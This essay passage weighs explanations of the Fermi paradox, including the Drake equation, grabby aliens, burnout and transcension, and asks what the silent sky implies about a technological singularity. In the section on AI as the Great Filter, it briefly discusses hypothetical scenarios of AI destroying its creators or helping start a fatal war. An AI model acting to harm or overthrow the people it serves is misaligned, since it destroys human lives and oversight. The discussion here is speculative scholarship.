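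These searches would miss small probes, and radio astronomers have checked only a tiny fraction of the galaxy's stars. Still, as of September 2026, nobody had found concrete signs of even simple life beyond Earth (Starr, 2026, *Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention*).

### Which premises could be false

We see no aliens, so at least one step in the reasoning for expecting to see them is wrong. But most of the possible errors would not count against the claim that a singularity is inevitable.

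| Explanation of the silence | What it would mean for the claim |
|---|---|
| Intelligent life is extremely rare | Evolution does not regularly produce it, but the civilisations that do exist could still all reach a singularity |
| Civilisations almost never reach a singularity | The claim is false for nearly all of them, and probably for us |
| Greater minds stay at home | No effect |
| Greater minds spread in ways we cannot detect | No effect |
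| Greater minds exist, but too far away for their light to have reached us | No effect |

Bostrom's *Where are they* uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it improbable that a lifeless planet will produce a civilisation we could see. Humans have already passed the filter if it is the origin of life, but not if it comes between industrialisation and spreading to other stars. *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* argues that if AI is easy to build, humans may be about to build it, so the filter must be behind us. That conclusion is too strong because it leaves out the last three rows of the table.

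### Why an empty galaxy need not be surprising

Astronomers often estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of suitable planets where life begins, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor.

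"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which the chance of a civilisation arising around a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, there is one civilisation per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a minority of draws with very large products raises it, and the median is only about nine.

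The real uncertainties are much wider. Sandberg and his co-authors gave the rate at which life begins a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Their model gives an average of 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but also a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in it. They then adjusted these odds for several kinds of negative evidence.

| Evidence | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
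|---|---|---|
| None yet considered | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The silence hardly changes their estimate of how long civilisations last. The median falls by about half at most, while the median for the share of planets where life begins falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷. When several factors could explain a result, the evidence mostly changes the estimate of the most uncertain one. They conclude that the silence is only weak evidence that humanity will soon die out.

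This conclusion depends on their assumption that between 1 and 100 per cent of intelligent species become detectable, which prevents their model from explaining the silence by a later step that almost every civilisation fails. They acknowledge that the result could change if this share were radically uncertain, and someone who seriously doubts that greater-than-human minds are possible might well think it is. Like Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' estimate of how rare intelligence is, the result also depends heavily on our ignorance about the origin of life. But the argument here needs only the modest conclusion that life may be rare enough to explain an empty sky without any later disaster.

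### Expanding civilisations that we could not see

In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) divide civilisations into loud ones, which expand quickly, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy, and quiet ones, which do not. They argue that loud civilisations probably exist even though we see none.

Hanson and his co-authors base their argument on how early humans appeared in the history of the universe. In the hard-steps model, a planet's chance of producing intelligent life rises steeply with time, and many stars will last far longer than the Sun. Most intelligent life should therefore appear in the distant future, so humans seem oddly early. They suggest that loud civilisations will fill the universe before then and leave no empty places where a species like ours could evolve, so such a species can only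 appear early.

We see no loud civilisations because they would arrive soon after their light. Light that set out at a given time in the past could have reached us by now from anywhere within a certain distance. A civilisation that set out at the same time, expanding at half the speed of light, could have reached us from up to half that distance, a region with one-eighth of the volume. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, the share is 73 per cent. If a civilisation had begun in this inner region, it would already be here, and humans would probably never have evolved. The faster civilisations expand, the smaller the outer region where we could see one that had not yet arrived.

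Hanson and his co-authors infer that loud civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light and already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. They estimate that our descendants would meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Under their model, singularities could therefore be fairly common across the universe even if none has occurred in our galaxy.

It also implies that quiet civilisations can be common in our galaxy only if very few of them become loud. Suppose that one in *R* quiet civilisations becomes loud. On the paper's middle estimates, *R* must be above 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy. If humans are typical, our own chance of becoming loud would then be below 1 in 10,000. In an online poll by one of the paper's authors, the median answer for humanity's *R* was about 2.5, which implies a 40 per cent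 chance of becoming loud and an otherwise empty galaxy.

The argument from our early date depends on the hard-steps model, which Mills and colleagues have given reasons to doubt. A quiet civilisation may also have had a singularity without spreading through space, so a high *R* does not necessarily mean singularities are rare.

### Burnout or stability

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, offer a reason why civilisations might stop growing before they become visible. Studies of cities have found that wages, patents and some other measures rise faster than population, roughly as population to the power 1.2. With an exponent β above 1, growth heads for infinity like von Foerster's curve, and a city avoids running out of resources only by finding a major innovation that resets the process. The time until it needs the next one is roughly proportional to

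1/N^(β−1)

where *N* is the population after the last innovation. At a β of 1.2, this time halves whenever the population grows 32-fold. If β rises above 2, perhaps because machines mostly deal with other machines, the intervals shrink so fast that they add up to a fixed deadline.

Wong and Bartlett propose that the internet is turning the world into a single city that follows the same rule. A civilisation would eventually need innovations faster than it could produce them, and would then burn out unless its members foresaw this and chose stability over growth. Wong and Bartlett cite the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals and the fall in nuclear warheads from more than 70,000 to fewer than 14,000 as small examples of such a choice.

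They admit that there is no evidence yet for the hypothesis, and it fits badly with the history of world population, whose growth stopped accelerating without a collapse and mostly without a plan. They allow that stability might come by accident. But a stable population and a steady supply of energy would not prevent people from building greater-than-human minds, so stability would be a permanent halt only if research ended too. They expect that survivors of a burnout might begin the cycle again.

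### AI as the filter

Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, suggests that civilisations develop dangerous AI before they can settle other planets, and so last only 100 to 200 years once they can communicate by radio. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, the number of such civilisations in the galaxy is about 0.01 times their lifetime in years, so there would be only one or two. But Garrett notes that biologists often choose values many orders of magnitude lower, and with those the galaxy would be silent whether or not AI destroyed civilisations.

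Gregory Lewis raises a more serious objection in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015). An AI that destroyed its makers would still exist and could spread through space, so we should see it, or it should have destroyed us already. Garrett writes that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel. His theory therefore requires the machines to die too, as they might in a nuclear war that AI helped to start. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes that machines never become conscious and stop working once their makers die out. But a machine doesn't obviously need consciousness to repair itself or build a probe.

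Lewis's objection is strong but not conclusive. A destructive AI might have no goals beyond its own planet, or it might spread unnoticed. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) describes AI that spreads widely but too thinly to leave a detectable trace.

Garrett's theory also counts against a singularity only in the version where AI helps to start a fatal war before it surpasses its makers, so that the singularity never happens. In the version where superhuman AI kills its makers, the singularity has already happened, and the absence of visible aliens is evidence only about what followed.

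### Whether every civilisation must fail or choose alike

Sandberg and his co-authors point out that a filter which stopped 99 per cent of civilisations would do little to explain why we see no aliens. If the galaxy had produced a million civilisations, 10,000 would get through, and a single one that expanded could fill it. This is a problem for any theory in which civilisations choose to stop growing or stay at home. Ivliev similarly objects to the astronomer Sergey Popov's argument that rational AI would see no reason to colonise the galaxy, since even a cautious AI might send out a few probes as insurance against disaster.

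Civilisations could all fail without all making the same choice if each faced a persistent risk. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) considers a civilisation in which a million people are able to destroy it, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year. The yearly risk is only 0.1 per cent, but half of all such civilisations would be gone after about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ would remain after 56,000 years. This could explain why we see no aliens, but not an absence of singularities, because about 90 per cent of these civilisations would survive the first century of this risk. If they needed only a century to build greater-than-human minds, most would reach a singularity before they were destroyed.

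Alien civilisations might also be active only intermittently. Blanco and colleagues note in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* that civilisations that are usually dormant would be hard to detect.

### Minds that turn inward

The futurist John Smart proposes that advanced minds everywhere lose interest in outer space. In his "transcension hypothesis", they move into ever smaller and denser computers, because these are faster and more energy-efficient, and end up in something like a black hole. In *The Goodness of the Universe* (Centauri Dreams, 2021), he suggests that advanced intelligence may be "developmentally-fated" to do this. If he is right, singularities could be universal and we would still see no aliens.

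The hypothesis is hard to test because its main prediction, that we see nobody, is also what we would expect if nobody were there. Smart has suggested that planets with signs of life should be scarcer in the older, inner part of the galaxy, where more civilisations would have had time to disappear. But they might be scarce there for other reasons, such as radiation from exploding stars. *Slysh haloes* (2026) offers a partial test, which is to look for the heat that even very efficient computers must give off. Large, cold computers around a star might be visible at wavelengths just under a millimetre. A search that found nothing would rule out only computers of that size and temperature. Smart's proposal also requires every civilisation to turn inward, and nobody has shown that physics or evolution would force them all to do so.

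### How far the silence should change our minds

The absence of visible aliens raises the probability of every explanation that predicts it, and adds most to those that were already plausible. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that civilisations almost never reach a singularity and a 90 per cent chance that they regularly do. Seeing no aliens then rules out the cases in which intelligence is common, singularities are regular and their effects are visible. The table shows what remains, assuming these three conditions are independent.

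| Chance beforehand that intelligence is rare | Chance that alien singularities would be visible | Chance afterwards that intelligence is rare | Chance afterwards that civilisations almost never reach a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 84% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| 10% | 90% | 37% | 37% |

People who already thought intelligence might well be rare should become more confident of that when they see no aliens, and only slightly more doubtful about a singularity on Earth. The absence of visible aliens is strong evidence against a singularity here only for people who were confident both that the galaxy is full of intelligent life and that a singularity would be visible from far away.

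The self-indication assumption supports that position, because it favours hypotheses with more observers like us. Hanson and his co-authors note that it raises the probability of a large *R* in proportion to *R*. A large *R* would mean that many civilisations arise and hardly any become loud. Evidence could also move people who reject the assumption towards that position. If astronomers found life on another planet that had begun independently of ours, the origin of life could no longer explain the silence. Unless some later evolutionary step were nearly impossible, a reader who holds the view in the second row of the table would have to move towards the view in the fourth.
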